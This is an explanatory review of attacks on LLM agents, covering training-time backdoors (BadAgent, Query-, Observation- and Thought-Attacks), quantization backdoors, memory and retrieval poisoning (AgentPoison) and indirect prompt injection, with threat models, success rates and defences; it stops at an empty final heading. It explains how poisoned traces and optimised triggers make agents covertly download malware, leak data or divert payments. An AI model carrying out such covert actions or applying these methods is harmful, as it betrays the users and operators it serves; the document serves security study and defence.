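# Jailbreak and poisoning attacks on LLM agents: training-time, persistent-memory and black-box threat models

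## How LLM agents work and what an attacker can reach

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM) plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. People use agents to write code, search the web, sort mail and move money. An attacker can try to turn an agent against its user through the model's training data, the memory the agent keeps between sessions, or the text it receives while it works. Each route requires access to a different part of the system.

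The model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. They train the model first on text from the internet, then on smaller sets of examples and human ratings. The later training teaches it to follow some instructions and refuse others. On its own, the model takes in text, returns text and retains nothing between calls. Everything else an agent does comes from ordinary software around the model, called the harness.

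### The agent loop

The harness works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list files. The harness runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again.

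Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a four-turn example in the documentation for its agent software. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them, requests another test run, and reports that the tests pass.

Codex resends the whole history on every pass through this loop. A sentence in a file that the agent opened on its second step is still in the prompt on its ninth, along with the user's request. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Early instructions can be lost in the summary, so Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

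Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, write the model's input at step t as a list:

Iₜ = [p_sys, Cₜ, Mₜ, Hₜ, Oₜ]

Here p_sys is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Cₜ is the dialogue of the current session, Mₜ the long-term memory, Hₜ the scheduled tasks and Oₜ the latest tool output, or observation. These items may come from very different people. Codex gives each message a role and ranks the roles by priority (system, developer, user, assistant), but the model still receives everything as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one that allows SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

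### An office assistant and where it is exposed

An office assistant, for example, might read its user's email, remember preferences and pay invoices. When the user asks it to pay whatever is due, the harness fetches relevant notes from memory, such as which account to pay from, and adds them to the request. The model requests an inbox search and receives two invoices as observations. It then looks up both suppliers in the company's knowledge base, a store of documents from which it retrieves material for the current task. It requests two payments and reports the total. Afterwards the assistant may save a note for next time, such as a supplier's new address.

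An attacker could intervene at any of these places:

| Part of the assistant | What it supplies | How an attacker could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The response to any given text | Poison the training data, or publish a tampered model that the office adopts |
| System prompt | Standing rules, such as a payment limit | Break into the operator's configuration |
| User's request | The task | Be the user, or take over the user's account |
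| Emails, attachments, web pages | Amounts, dates, account numbers | Send an email or edit a page |
| Memory | Preferences and past cases | Edit the store, or supply text that the assistant then saves |
| Knowledge base | Supplier records and procedures | Add or alter a document |
| Tools and skills | Available actions and how to perform them | Supply a malicious plug-in |
| Scheduled tasks | Jobs that run with no user present | Get the assistant to schedule one |

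Some of these openings are much harder to exploit than others. Anyone can email an invoice, but few people can alter the weights of a model that a large company hosts. An office that downloads a free model from a public repository, however, depends on the uploader not having tampered with it.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, finds a mismatch between the trust each source deserves and the trust it gets. In a typical deployment, the developer's instructions should outrank the operator's, the operator's should outrank the user's, and content from the environment (emails, web pages, tool results) should come last. Yet most agents implicitly treat that content as highly trustworthy. The office assistant, for example, needs the email to know how much to pay. It could not do its job if it ignored its least trustworthy source, which is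 much of why a simple filter does not solve the problem.

### How retrieval and memory work

A store soon holds more notes than fit in a prompt, so the harness has to choose among them. A common method uses an embedder, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Real embedders produce hundreds of numbers or more per text, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the request to pay this week's invoices becomes (0.96, 0.28) and that the store holds four notes, one of them planted:

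| Note in the store | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers get their money on Fridays | (1, 0) | 0.96 |
| False bank details for a supplier (planted) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 |
| Ask before any large payment | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| No meetings before ten | (0, 1) | 0.28 |

The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Because all these vectors have length one, that equals the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, which for the Friday note is 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96. A harness that takes the two best matches puts the Friday note and the false bank details into the prompt. The planted note only had to be among the top two, and it displaced the note about large payments, which would otherwise have come second and might have stopped the theft.

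The score measures closeness of meaning, not whether a note is true or who wrote it. An attacker who can run the embedder can compute these scores in advance and optimise an attack against them, as AgentPoison did in 2024. Besides embeddings, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists keyword matching, graph search and mixtures of the three as retrieval methods. The agent that Xu and colleagues tested doesn't rank notes. Its harness loads a whole memory file into the model's context at the start of every session, so a line planted in that file reaches the model without being ranked.

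Memory combines this reading step with a writing step. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, define both over a series of sessions:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ denotes the contents of the store after session t. The write function U takes the old contents, Mₜ₋₁, and the record of the session, τₜ, and produces Mₜ. The read function ρ takes Mₜ₋₁ and the user's new request, xₜ, and returns the notes cₜ that go into the prompt. The similarity search above is one possible ρ.

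The record τₜ contains the request, the agent's actions, the observations and the final response. The write function U therefore processes the text of every email that the assistant opened, so a stranger with no access to the store can supply part of its input. Yang and colleagues give an example close to the office assistant, in which an email misstates how the user wants outgoing invoices handled. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a preference and apply it to all future invoices, even after the email has left the context window.

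What gets saved depends on the design. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The agent follows a standing policy in its system prompt, often a vague one, to save whatever seems relevant.
- Compaction, or the end of a session, moves a summary of the conversation into the store.
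- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, which developers call a skill.

An explicit instruction determines what the agent stores, while the other channels leave that choice to the model. Dash and colleagues consider saved procedures the most damaging target because the agent executes them step by step, whereas saved facts only inform its reasoning.

A longer context window improves recall within a session, but unlike persistent memory, its contents do not automatically carry over to the next one, as Lin and colleagues point out. After an attack, starting a new conversation clears the context but leaves the persistent memory store unchanged.

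### Jailbreaks, injections, poisoning and backdoors

The common names for attacks overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Jailbreak" refers to the result, "indirect prompt injection" to the route, "poisoning" to what the attacker corrupts, and "backdoor" to how the harmful behaviour stays hidden.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or agent to do what its safety rules forbid. For example, a user might get the office assistant to draft a fraudulent letter by framing the request as role-play. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is typically the victim. NIST defines a jailbreak as something the system's main user does, but it also lists jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection, since injected text can use the same tricks.

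*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. For example, an email might cause an office's assistant to divert a payment to a stranger's account. The email is a jailbreak if the assistant's rules forbid payments to new accounts without approval, but only an injection if they allow payments to any account. The office loses the same money in either case. Studies that use different definitions can therefore classify the same event differently.

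Poisoning means corrupting something the system later relies on. An attacker can poison training data, which changes the weights when the developer next trains on it, or tamper with the model directly. Memory poisoning inserts false or malicious content into an agent's memory or knowledge base without changing the weights. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) adds skill poisoning, in which the attacker supplies a compromised skill, plug-in or tool.

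A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger (a word, phrase or condition) is present. Backdoors are usually stored in the model's weights, and BadAgent showed in 2024 that attackers could train them into the models behind agents. A training-time backdoor can also be a jailbreak. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes (trains further) a safety-trained model so that it answers harmful requests when they come with a secret trigger and refuses them otherwise.

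Memory can also hold something very like a backdoor. The hardest level in *MemPoison*'s (2026) classification is a stored instruction that lies dormant until a particular task comes up. In its example, the agent copies an outsider on the end-of-month financial report. An injected email could plant such an instruction in the office assistant's memory, and the user would trigger it by asking for the report. That request is routine, and on other days the assistant behaves normally. The location still matters greatly to a defender, because an auditor can in principle find the instruction in memory and delete it, whereas Chu observes that a payload in the weights leaves no trace there.

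### The questions that define a threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change and when. Across studies of agents, threat models differ mostly in what the attacker can write, what they know, when they act, whether they must be present when the harm occurs, and how long the effect lasts.

Realistic attacks differ from demanding ones mainly in the write access they assume. Dash and colleagues let their attacker place content in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs, but give it no direct access to the memory, the system prompt or the user's side of the conversation. Other studies assume the attacker can already insert entries into the memory store, so they skip the step of getting the agent to write them.

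An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with full access to a component's internals, to black-box, with access only to the system's inputs and outputs or less. Studies have to specify this knowledge for each component. The attacker in *InjecMEM* (2026), for example, knows nothing of the memory store or the embedder but initially has full access to the main model's weights, so neither label fits the attack as a whole. Black-box access also varies widely. A chatbot user can try a hundred inputs and read every answer, while someone who emails an invoice to the office assistant may never see a reply.

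The attacker may act during training or while the agent is in use. Chu sorts attacks by the delay between the attacker's action and the harm, which can occur within the same model call, later in the same session, or in another session after a write to memory. A payload in the model's weights may stay dormant for thousands of sessions or never activate.

If a backdoor is triggered long after it is planted, the attacker may no longer be able to supply the trigger. NIST describes backdoor attacks on older, predictive systems in which the attacker must control both the training data and the later input, because they have to show the trigger to the finished model. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* (2026) publishes a tampered model for coding agents and then has no control over it, including who runs it or in which harness. The trigger must therefore appear in the victim's context without the attacker's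 help, so the attacker designs it to match how common harnesses format their prompts. This makes the attack harder to build, but the victim cannot catch the attacker supplying the trigger.

How long an attack lasts is separate from how long it takes to start. A planted note about the month-end report may do nothing for four weeks and then take effect every month until someone deletes it. The test of duration is more severe for changes to the weights. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* requires the hidden behaviour to survive later safety training and defences aimed at backdoors, whereas *InjecMEM* tests whether a planted entry is still retrieved after the memory store has filled with harmless material.

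"Black-box" describes what an attacker knows and "persistent" describes how long the effect lasts, so one attack can be both. Xu and colleagues study attacks in which an outsider with no access to the agent's internals plants text once in something the agent reads. The agent's own memory or schedule then repeats the harm without further action from the attacker. An attack can also be neither, as with GCG, which Chu classes as white-box and one-shot. GCG uses a model's gradients (a measure of how its output responds to small changes) to find an effective jailbreak text.

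The answers also decide what a reported success rate means. For attacks that pass through memory, Xu and colleagues split the rate into two factors:

attack success rate = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger | plant)

With GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, 25.0% of attempts to plant an instruction in long-term memory succeeded. Of the planted instructions, 44.4% later caused harm, so the overall success rate was 11.1%. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* begins its memory tests with the contaminated entry already in place, so under its method the same GLM-5 run would score 44% instead of 11%.

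## 2024: backdoors trained into the model

In 2023 open models were far worse than GPT-4 at agent tasks. Developers tried to close the gap by fine-tuning them on traces, step-by-step records of tasks that a stronger model had completed. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) released AgentInstruct, a dataset of 1,866 traces covering six kinds of task, including online shopping, web navigation and operating-system commands. GPT-4 produced most of the traces, and a filter kept the runs that had gone well. Each trace contains a request, followed by the model's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation for every step.

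A model fine-tuned on traces learns to imitate their reasoning and actions, so whoever writes the traces influences what the agent does. In 2024, two groups of researchers used AgentInstruct to show how an attacker could exploit this.

### Triggers in requests and in search results

In February 2024 Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, set out the forms that an agent backdoor can take. They write q for the user's request, taᵢ for the thought and action at step i, and oᵢ for the observation that follows. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded steps as probable as possible. For each trace it tries to increase the product

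∏ᵢ π_θ(taᵢ | q, ta₁, o₁, …, taᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁)

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to a step, given everything before it. The product has one factor per step, and an attacker who writes the trace can alter any of them. In a chatbot that answers directly, only the final answer is open to this kind of tampering.

The researchers call an attack a Query-Attack when the trigger is in the user's request and the agent's final result changes. In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in something the agent reads while working, so the malicious behaviour can start only after the first observation. A Thought-Attack alters the agent's intermediate steps but leaves the final answer correct.

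The researchers tested the Query-Attack and the Observation-Attack on a shopping agent built on a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters (weights). In the Query-Attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas products. In the Observation-Attack, the agent searched normally but chose Adidas whenever the brand appeared in the results. The researchers had GPT-4 write 50 poisoned traces for each attack, mixed different numbers of them into AgentInstruct, and tested the resulting agents on 100 requests for sneakers:

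| Poisoned traces | Share of shopping traces | Success, trigger in request | Success, trigger in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the first row is how often an agent with no backdoor happened to behave as the attacker wanted. Fifty poisoned traces made up 12.5% of the shopping data but 2.6% of the whole dataset. Adding about 3,800 ordinary chatbot conversations reduced the poisoned share of the whole dataset to 0.9%. The Query-Attack still succeeded 99% of the time, while the Observation-Attack's success rate dropped to 64%.

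Users would have had trouble noticing the Query-Attack. On 200 shopping requests that did not involve sneakers, the backdoored agents recommended Adidas at most 1% of the time. When asked for sneakers, the agent trained on 50 poisoned traces completed the task slightly more often than the clean agent. But its purchases matched the requests less well, and its average score fell from 65 to 48.

When the researchers broadened the trigger to include shirts, boots and other goods that Adidas sells, the success rate fell to 68% for the Query-Attack and 61% for the Observation-Attack. They suggest this happened because the clean data already contained requests for such goods that ended with other brands. An attacker who picks a common phrase as the trigger has to outweigh the clean examples that contain it.

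For the Thought-Attack, they trained an agent on a different dataset, ToolBench, in which three tools could handle translation. They varied the share of translation traces that used one particular tool. The agent became more likely to call that tool and completed its tasks about as well as a clean agent. If an attacker ran the tool, the user would get a correct translation and the attacker would get a copy of the text, which checking the agent's answers would not reveal. The attacker could even make every translation trace use that tool, since the choice looks reasonable in any single trace.

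Yang, Bi and colleagues also tried a detector, developed for text classifiers, that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases, it missed at least 95% of Query-Attack cases and every Observation-Attack case. Even when they specified which step to inspect, it missed more than 80% of Query-Attack cases and every Observation-Attack case. They think the malicious phrase was too small a part of a long passage of reasoning to stand out. Each form of the attack had only one main target task, however, so the results are better evidence that these backdoors are possible than of how well they work in general.

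### How BadAgent turns clean data into poisoned data

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, trained agents to do more obvious harm, such as downloading malware. To poison a clean trace from AgentInstruct, they inserted a trigger and added a covert operation to the agent's response.

In one example, a user asks how many files a directory contains, and the poisoned version of the request includes a short, harmless-looking phrase. In the next turn the agent downloads a malicious program, and then the original trace resumes and ends with the correct count. The fine-tuning data also include clean traces with neither the phrase nor the download, so the model learns to covertly download the program only when it sees the trigger phrase.

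The researchers distinguish active from passive attacks. In an active attack, the attacker enters the trigger in the agent's input. In a passive attack, the attacker places it in the agent's environment, such as a web page, and waits for the agent to find it. They tested an active attack on one task and passive attacks on two others:

| Task | Trigger | Covert operation | Success with AdaLoRA | Success with QLoRA |
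|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system commands | Phrase in the instruction (active) | Download a malicious program | 85–90% | 95–100% |
| Web navigation | Hidden button on a page (passive) | Click the button | 100% | 91–100% |
| Online shopping | Particular product in a shop (passive) | Buy the product | 94–100% | 94–100% |

AdaLoRA and QLoRA are fine-tuning methods that save computing power by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The ranges cover ChatGLM3-6B, which has about six billion parameters, and AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, two versions of Llama 2 that Zeng and colleagues had trained on agent tasks.

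None of the backdoored agents performed the covert operation without the trigger. The original models did not perform it even with the trigger, so the behaviour came from the poisoned training.

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the agents still did their ordinary work, using the follow-step ratio, which is the share of correct operations excluding the one the attacker added. On clean operating-system tasks, the backdoored agents scored 61–72% and the original models 67–71%. In shopping, the backdoored agents scored 86–99% and the originals 92–100%. In web navigation, the backdoored agents scored 69–92% and the originals 69%. Ordinary testing would therefore have given little sign of a backdoor.

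The trigger sometimes disrupted the rest of the job. In five of the six operating-system runs, the follow-step ratio was lower with the trigger than without it, and in one it fell from 61% to 37%. But the ratio stayed at 77% or higher with the trigger in shopping and web navigation. Disruption could expose the attack, since a user might notice that something is wrong if an agent downloads malware and then fails to count the files as asked.

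### Few test cases and a large share of poison

These percentages come from very few test cases. AgentInstruct contains 195 operating-system traces, 351 shopping traces and 122 web-navigation traces, and Wang and colleagues set aside a tenth of each for testing, or about 20, 35 and 12 traces. They averaged five runs, but in any one run a single failure on the operating-system task changes the result by five percentage points. A score of 17 out of 20, or 85%, is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The web-navigation test is also simpler than it sounds, because each trace has only one step, in which the agent looks at a page and chooses one action.

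Wang and colleagues describe their backdoor data as small, at most 500 samples. That would be a tiny part of the data used to train a commercial model, but it would be three quarters of the 668 traces available across the three tasks. The main runs poisoned 50% of the fine-tuning data.

Another experiment varied the share of poisoned data for ChatGLM3-6B. On the operating-system task, the attack's success rate with AdaLoRA was 85% at the highest share, 70% at 60%, and 35% at 20%. With QLoRA, it was 100% at all three. In shopping and web navigation, the success rates with AdaLoRA were still 86% and 91%, respectively, at the lowest share. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the task and the training method. The exact shares are uncertain because the results listed under 100% poison are identical to those of the main runs, which the paper describes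 as 50% poisoned.

The shopping experiments by Yang, Bi and colleagues are better evidence that a small share of poisoned examples can be enough, although their backdoor only changed which brand the agent bought. The share matters most when an attacker can only slip examples into someone else's dataset, which researchers examined more closely in 2025. An attacker who trains the whole model can use as many poisoned examples as they like, provided the agent still works well enough for people to want it. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, generated 2,500 samples for each trigger pattern.

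### The attacker publishes the model

Wang and colleagues call BadAgent a white-box attack and write that it requires very high permission levels. The attacker needs that access only to the copy they train, not to the victim's computers or training process. They can download a public model, add the backdoor and publish the result. In one of the paper's two scenarios the victim uses the published weights as they are, and in the other the victim fine-tunes them first. In both, the attacker's main problem is persuading someone to adopt the model.

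They compare the first scenario to using ChatGPT directly, which is misleading because OpenAI hosts that model itself. The attack fits open models much better. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) defines this kind of access more precisely. Its attacker controls the fine-tuning and uploads the model to a public site, but cannot change the victim's software or system prompt, see the victim's requests, or alter the model after uploading it.

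The backdoor also needs a trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, stresses that the implant and the trigger are separate and that different people may supply them. BadAgent's active attack requires the attacker to type into the deployed agent. This might be possible with a public customer-service agent, but is much less likely with one that only a company's engineers can use. An attacker who can already instruct an agent with command-line access may not need a backdoor, because the agent might run a harmful command on request, so a backdoor is most useful when the agent would otherwise refuse.

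In the passive attacks, the attacker must list a product in a shop that the agent visits or control part of a page that it opens, but needs no access to the agent's input. An attacker who does not know who has adopted the model may have to plant the trigger and hope that an affected agent comes across it.

Other backdoors avoid this step. In the Query-Attack, an ordinary customer triggers the backdoor by asking for sneakers. Zhang and Pei use combinations of ordinary terms from a professional field as triggers. Their attacker offers the model as a specialist assistant for that field, so users are likely to type the terms while working. The agent then looks up stored information about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request. *SilentCall*, an attack by Pallakonda and colleagues summarised in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), uses the date as its trigger.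 Its agents behave normally until a chosen year, after which they leak login credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

| Attack | What activates it | Who supplies the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadAgent, active | A phrase in the agent's input | The attacker, who needs access to the deployed agent |
| BadAgent, passive | A button or product on a website | The attacker, through a site that the agent visits |
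| Query-Attack | A request for a type of product | The user, unknowingly |
| Observation-Attack | A brand in the search results | The shop, unknowingly |
| Zhang and Pei | Ordinary terms from a field of work | The user, unknowingly |
| SilentCall | The date | Nobody |

If a trigger occurs in normal use, the attacker needs less access but has less control over when the harm happens. If the trigger is a common request, a tester may set it off by accident before the agent is deployed. An unusual phrase is less likely to come up in testing, but someone has to get it into the agent's input.

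### Fine-tuning on clean data as a defence

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data might remove a backdoor in the process, because such training sometimes makes a model forget earlier behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this on the operating-system and shopping tasks. They used half of each task's data to implant the backdoor and a separate 30% as clean data for the defence, with QLoRA for both stages.

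The defense barely reduced attack success. On the operating-system task, the average rose from 98.3% to 100% when the defender knew which layers of the network the attacker had changed, and fell to 96.7% when the defender didn't. On the shopping task, the averages fell by at most one percentage point. Attack success stayed at or above 90% for every agent.

A likely reason is that the clean traces did not contain the trigger, so training on them did not show the model how to behave properly when it appeared. The weaker results for broad shopping triggers fit this explanation, because the clean data in that case did include examples that contradicted the backdoor.

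The test was small, however. Thirty per cent of the data is about 58 operating-system traces or 105 shopping traces, and the defender tried only one fine-tuning method, a parameter-efficient one. The experiment also did not cover web navigation or backdoors implanted with AdaLoRA. It is good evidence that a little clean fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it does not show that longer or different training would fail.

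Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with another kind of fine-tuning. Their defender knows neither the trigger nor the harmful action. The defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to behave properly when that trigger appears. The hope is that the unknown backdoor will disappear along with the known one. (Other defences try to reconstruct the unknown trigger.)

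Installing the second backdoor erased the original in 56 of 100 cases where the second took hold. The original survived intact in 15 cases and partly in another 10. In the other 19, the agent still recognised the old trigger but no longer performed the old action, and sometimes performed the new one instead. The second stage of training removed nearly all the backdoors that remained. After that stage, the original attack had a success rate below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that the researchers traced in detail.

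This result does not contradict BadAgent's, because the defender trained on triggered examples as well as clean ones, but it suggests that some agent backdoors are easier to remove than BadAgent's clean-data test implied. The source of the poisoned traces also mattered. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first stage and rebuilt them with traces from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the same defensive training erased four of the five.

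Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests backdoors in language models, though not in agents, against fine-tuning that the attacker neither controls nor can predict. In its attack, P-Trojan, the attacker chooses a trigger for which learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks push the model in similar directions, so ordinary training is less likely to undo the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies software-engineering agents that go through harmless fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It, too, finds that how an attacker trains the backdoor can affect whether it still works afterwards.

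### Tests on newer models

BadAgent used models that were small even when the study appeared and are now about three years old. Agents built on them often performed poorly. The clean Llama 2 agent that Yang, Bi and colleagues trained completed only 11% of its operating-system tasks. A backdoor that leaves such an agent's performance unchanged may still affect the performance of a more capable one.

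In the 2026 benchmark *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues report success rates of only 7–27% for an attack called BadAgent on five large open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They inserted triggers into the agent's planning text while it was running, rather than training a backdoor into the weights as the original BadAgent does. Their results therefore cannot settle whether BadAgent's training method would work on these larger models.

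Closer tests come from researchers who did change the weights, though on different tasks and relatively small models. Huang and colleagues implanted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and their attacks usually succeeded almost every time the trigger appeared. They also found that an attack can have a high success rate even when the agent is otherwise useless. Six of their training configurations produced 100% attack success, but the agent completed no more than 8% of ordinary tasks, so few people would keep using it for long.

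Liu and Yan tested six Qwen3.5 and Hammer2.1 models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Their backdoor depends on quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Many slightly different weights round to the same stored value. An attacker can therefore adjust a backdoored model until it behaves well at full precision, while making sure that its weights still round to the malicious version:

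Q(θ_published) = Q(θ_backdoored)

Here Q stands for the rounding. In tests at full precision, the published models never performed the harmful action, even with the trigger present. After quantization, the attack succeeded in 76–100% of cases under the most effective format for each model and task. An earlier method for attacking text generators worked poorly on agents because the quantized model could no longer write valid tool calls. Liu and Yan avoided this by not changing the layers most responsible for formatting those calls.

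A final demonstration used the same nine-billion-parameter model file on two servers. The model behaved normally on the server that ran it at full precision, but performed the attacker's action on every test request on the server that compressed its weights to four bits. A company that audits the full-precision model and then deploys a compressed version has therefore not tested the agent its users will run.

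## 2024: poisoning an agent's stored memory with AgentPoison

BadAgent and its successors hide backdoors in a model's weights. AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, July 2024) produces similar behaviour without altering the agent's model. The attacker adds a few malicious examples to the agent's store of past cases. When a later request contains a trigger, the agent retrieves those examples and the model copies them.

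### Examples in place of training

Each entry in the store pairs a past request with its solution. The harness adds the entries whose requests are most similar to the new one to the prompt, and the model imitates their solutions. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, and the effect lasts only while the entries are in the prompt.

A poisoned entry pairs an ordinary request, with the trigger inserted, and a solution that the attacker wants the agent to copy. Let D′ be the store after poisoning, q a request of the kind the agent normally receives, z the trigger, and q ⊕ z the request with the trigger inserted. As before, ρ is the read function, so ρ(D′, q) is the set of examples that the agent retrieves for q. The attacker wants to make two probabilities as high as possible:

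Pr[ LLM(q ⊕ z, ρ(D′, q ⊕ z)) = a_bad ]

Pr[ LLM(q, ρ(D′, q)) = a_normal ]

LLM(…) is the action the model chooses when given a request and some examples. The top line describes the attack, in which the trigger leads to the attacker's chosen action, a_bad. In the bottom line, requests without the trigger still lead to the normal action, a_normal, which keeps the attack hidden.

Poisoned entries can look correct. For a driving agent, Chen and colleagues took genuine records in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger. Each entry shows a sensible action when checked individually, but together they can encourage the model to associate the trigger with stopping. For the other two agents, the researchers changed the recorded solutions, which they concede is easier to detect.

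Removing this backdoor requires finding and deleting the poisoned entries. Replacing the model with a newer one does not remove it, because the new model reads the same memory store.

### How the trigger controls retrieval

A store with thousands of ordinary cases usually contains better matches for a request than the attacker's few entries. The attacker therefore looks for a trigger that moves any request containing it into a part of the embedding space with no ordinary entries. The poisoned entries contain the same trigger, so they end up there too.

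Two dimensions are again enough to show the idea. Suppose that a plain request has the vector (0.96, 0.28) and that inserting the trigger moves it to (−0.6, 0.8):

| Entry in the store | Vector | Similarity to the plain request | Similarity to the request with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example A | (1, 0) | 0.96 | −0.60 |
| Ordinary example B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Poisoned example A | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.60 | 0.96 |
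| Poisoned example B | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.00 | 0.94 |

An agent that retrieves the two best matches gets only ordinary examples for the plain request and only poisoned ones for the request with the trigger.

Chen and colleagues search for such a trigger with an objective that has four terms. The uniqueness term rewards triggers that move requests far from the clusters of ordinary entries. The compactness term rewards triggers that bring different requests close together, so that a new request with the trigger lands next to the poisoned entries whatever its topic.

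The target term, which concerns the model rather than the embedder, favours triggers that make the malicious action likely once the poisoned examples are in the prompt. The coherence term favours triggers to which a small language model assigns high probability in context, so that the request still reads like normal text.

The researchers removed one term at a time and measured how often the trigger retrieved nothing but poisoned entries. They tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, all using GPT-3.5:

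| Terms used | Driving | Questions | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 80.0% | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| No uniqueness | 57.4% | 25.5% | 65.6% |
| No compactness | 63.0% | 38.6% | 82.0% |
| No target | 81.3% | 57.1% | 90.2% |
| No coherence | 83.5% | 67.7% | 95.4% |

The attack's success depends mostly on the two terms that control position in the embedding space. Dropping the target term lowered the rate at which retrieved examples led to the malicious action by only one to seven percentage points. On the health-records agent, the share of tests with the final harmful effect rose from 58.3% to 83.6%. The model evidently copies bad examples readily even without a trigger designed to encourage it.

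### Who could carry out the attack

AgentPoison assumes three kinds of access:

- **Write access to part of the store.** The attacker can insert a small number of entries exactly as written.
- **White-box access to an embedder.** The attacker can use its gradients to search for a trigger.
- **A trigger in the user's request.** Someone or something has to insert it when the agent is in use.

Write access depends on the deployment. Chen and colleagues mention stores hosted by outside companies and knowledge bases built from unverified text, such as Wikipedia pages that anyone can edit. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a study of agents that handle cryptocurrency, adds weakly secured online databases and memory shared between agents, where one compromised agent can overwrite what another will read. In the study's demonstration on a test network, the researchers wrote an instruction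 straight into an agent's database, and the agent then sent a user's transfer to the attacker instead of the recipient the user named. That attack needed no optimised trigger, so an attacker who can write to a store may have simpler options than AgentPoison.

The embedder is the easiest requirement to meet, because the attacker can use a public one as a stand-in for the victim's. Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on each of five open embedders and tested them on the others and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which outsiders can reach only through an API. They report that the triggers generally transferred well, especially between embedders trained in similar ways. Their explanation is that a region far from ordinary text in one embedder is likely to be far from it in another trained on similar data.

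The attacker also needs some idea of what the store contains, because the uniqueness term measures distance from the store's ordinary entries. The researchers had the agents' published datasets, but an attacker facing a private store would have to guess at its contents or find similar material.

The attacker's biggest obstacle is getting the trigger into the agent's input. The optimised triggers are odd combinations of words that users are unlikely to type by chance. The driving agent's input is mostly a machine-written description of the car's speed and the objects around it, so the attacker would have to interfere with the software that writes it. Gowda (2026) points out in *MEMSAD* that supplying the trigger requires access to the query channel, for example through control of the user interface or a prompt injection.

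Few attackers would meet all these requirements. A Wikipedia editor can add text but cannot put the trigger phrase into other people's questions. A company that hosts the retrieval service could write to the store, but it wouldn't need a trigger because it could return any examples it liked. An employee who can both edit the store and use the agent meets all the requirements, and could activate the attack with a request that looks harmless in the logs. A supplier that controls both the store and the app through which users reach the agent also meets them, as does anyone who has broken into such a supplier.

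### Results on three agents

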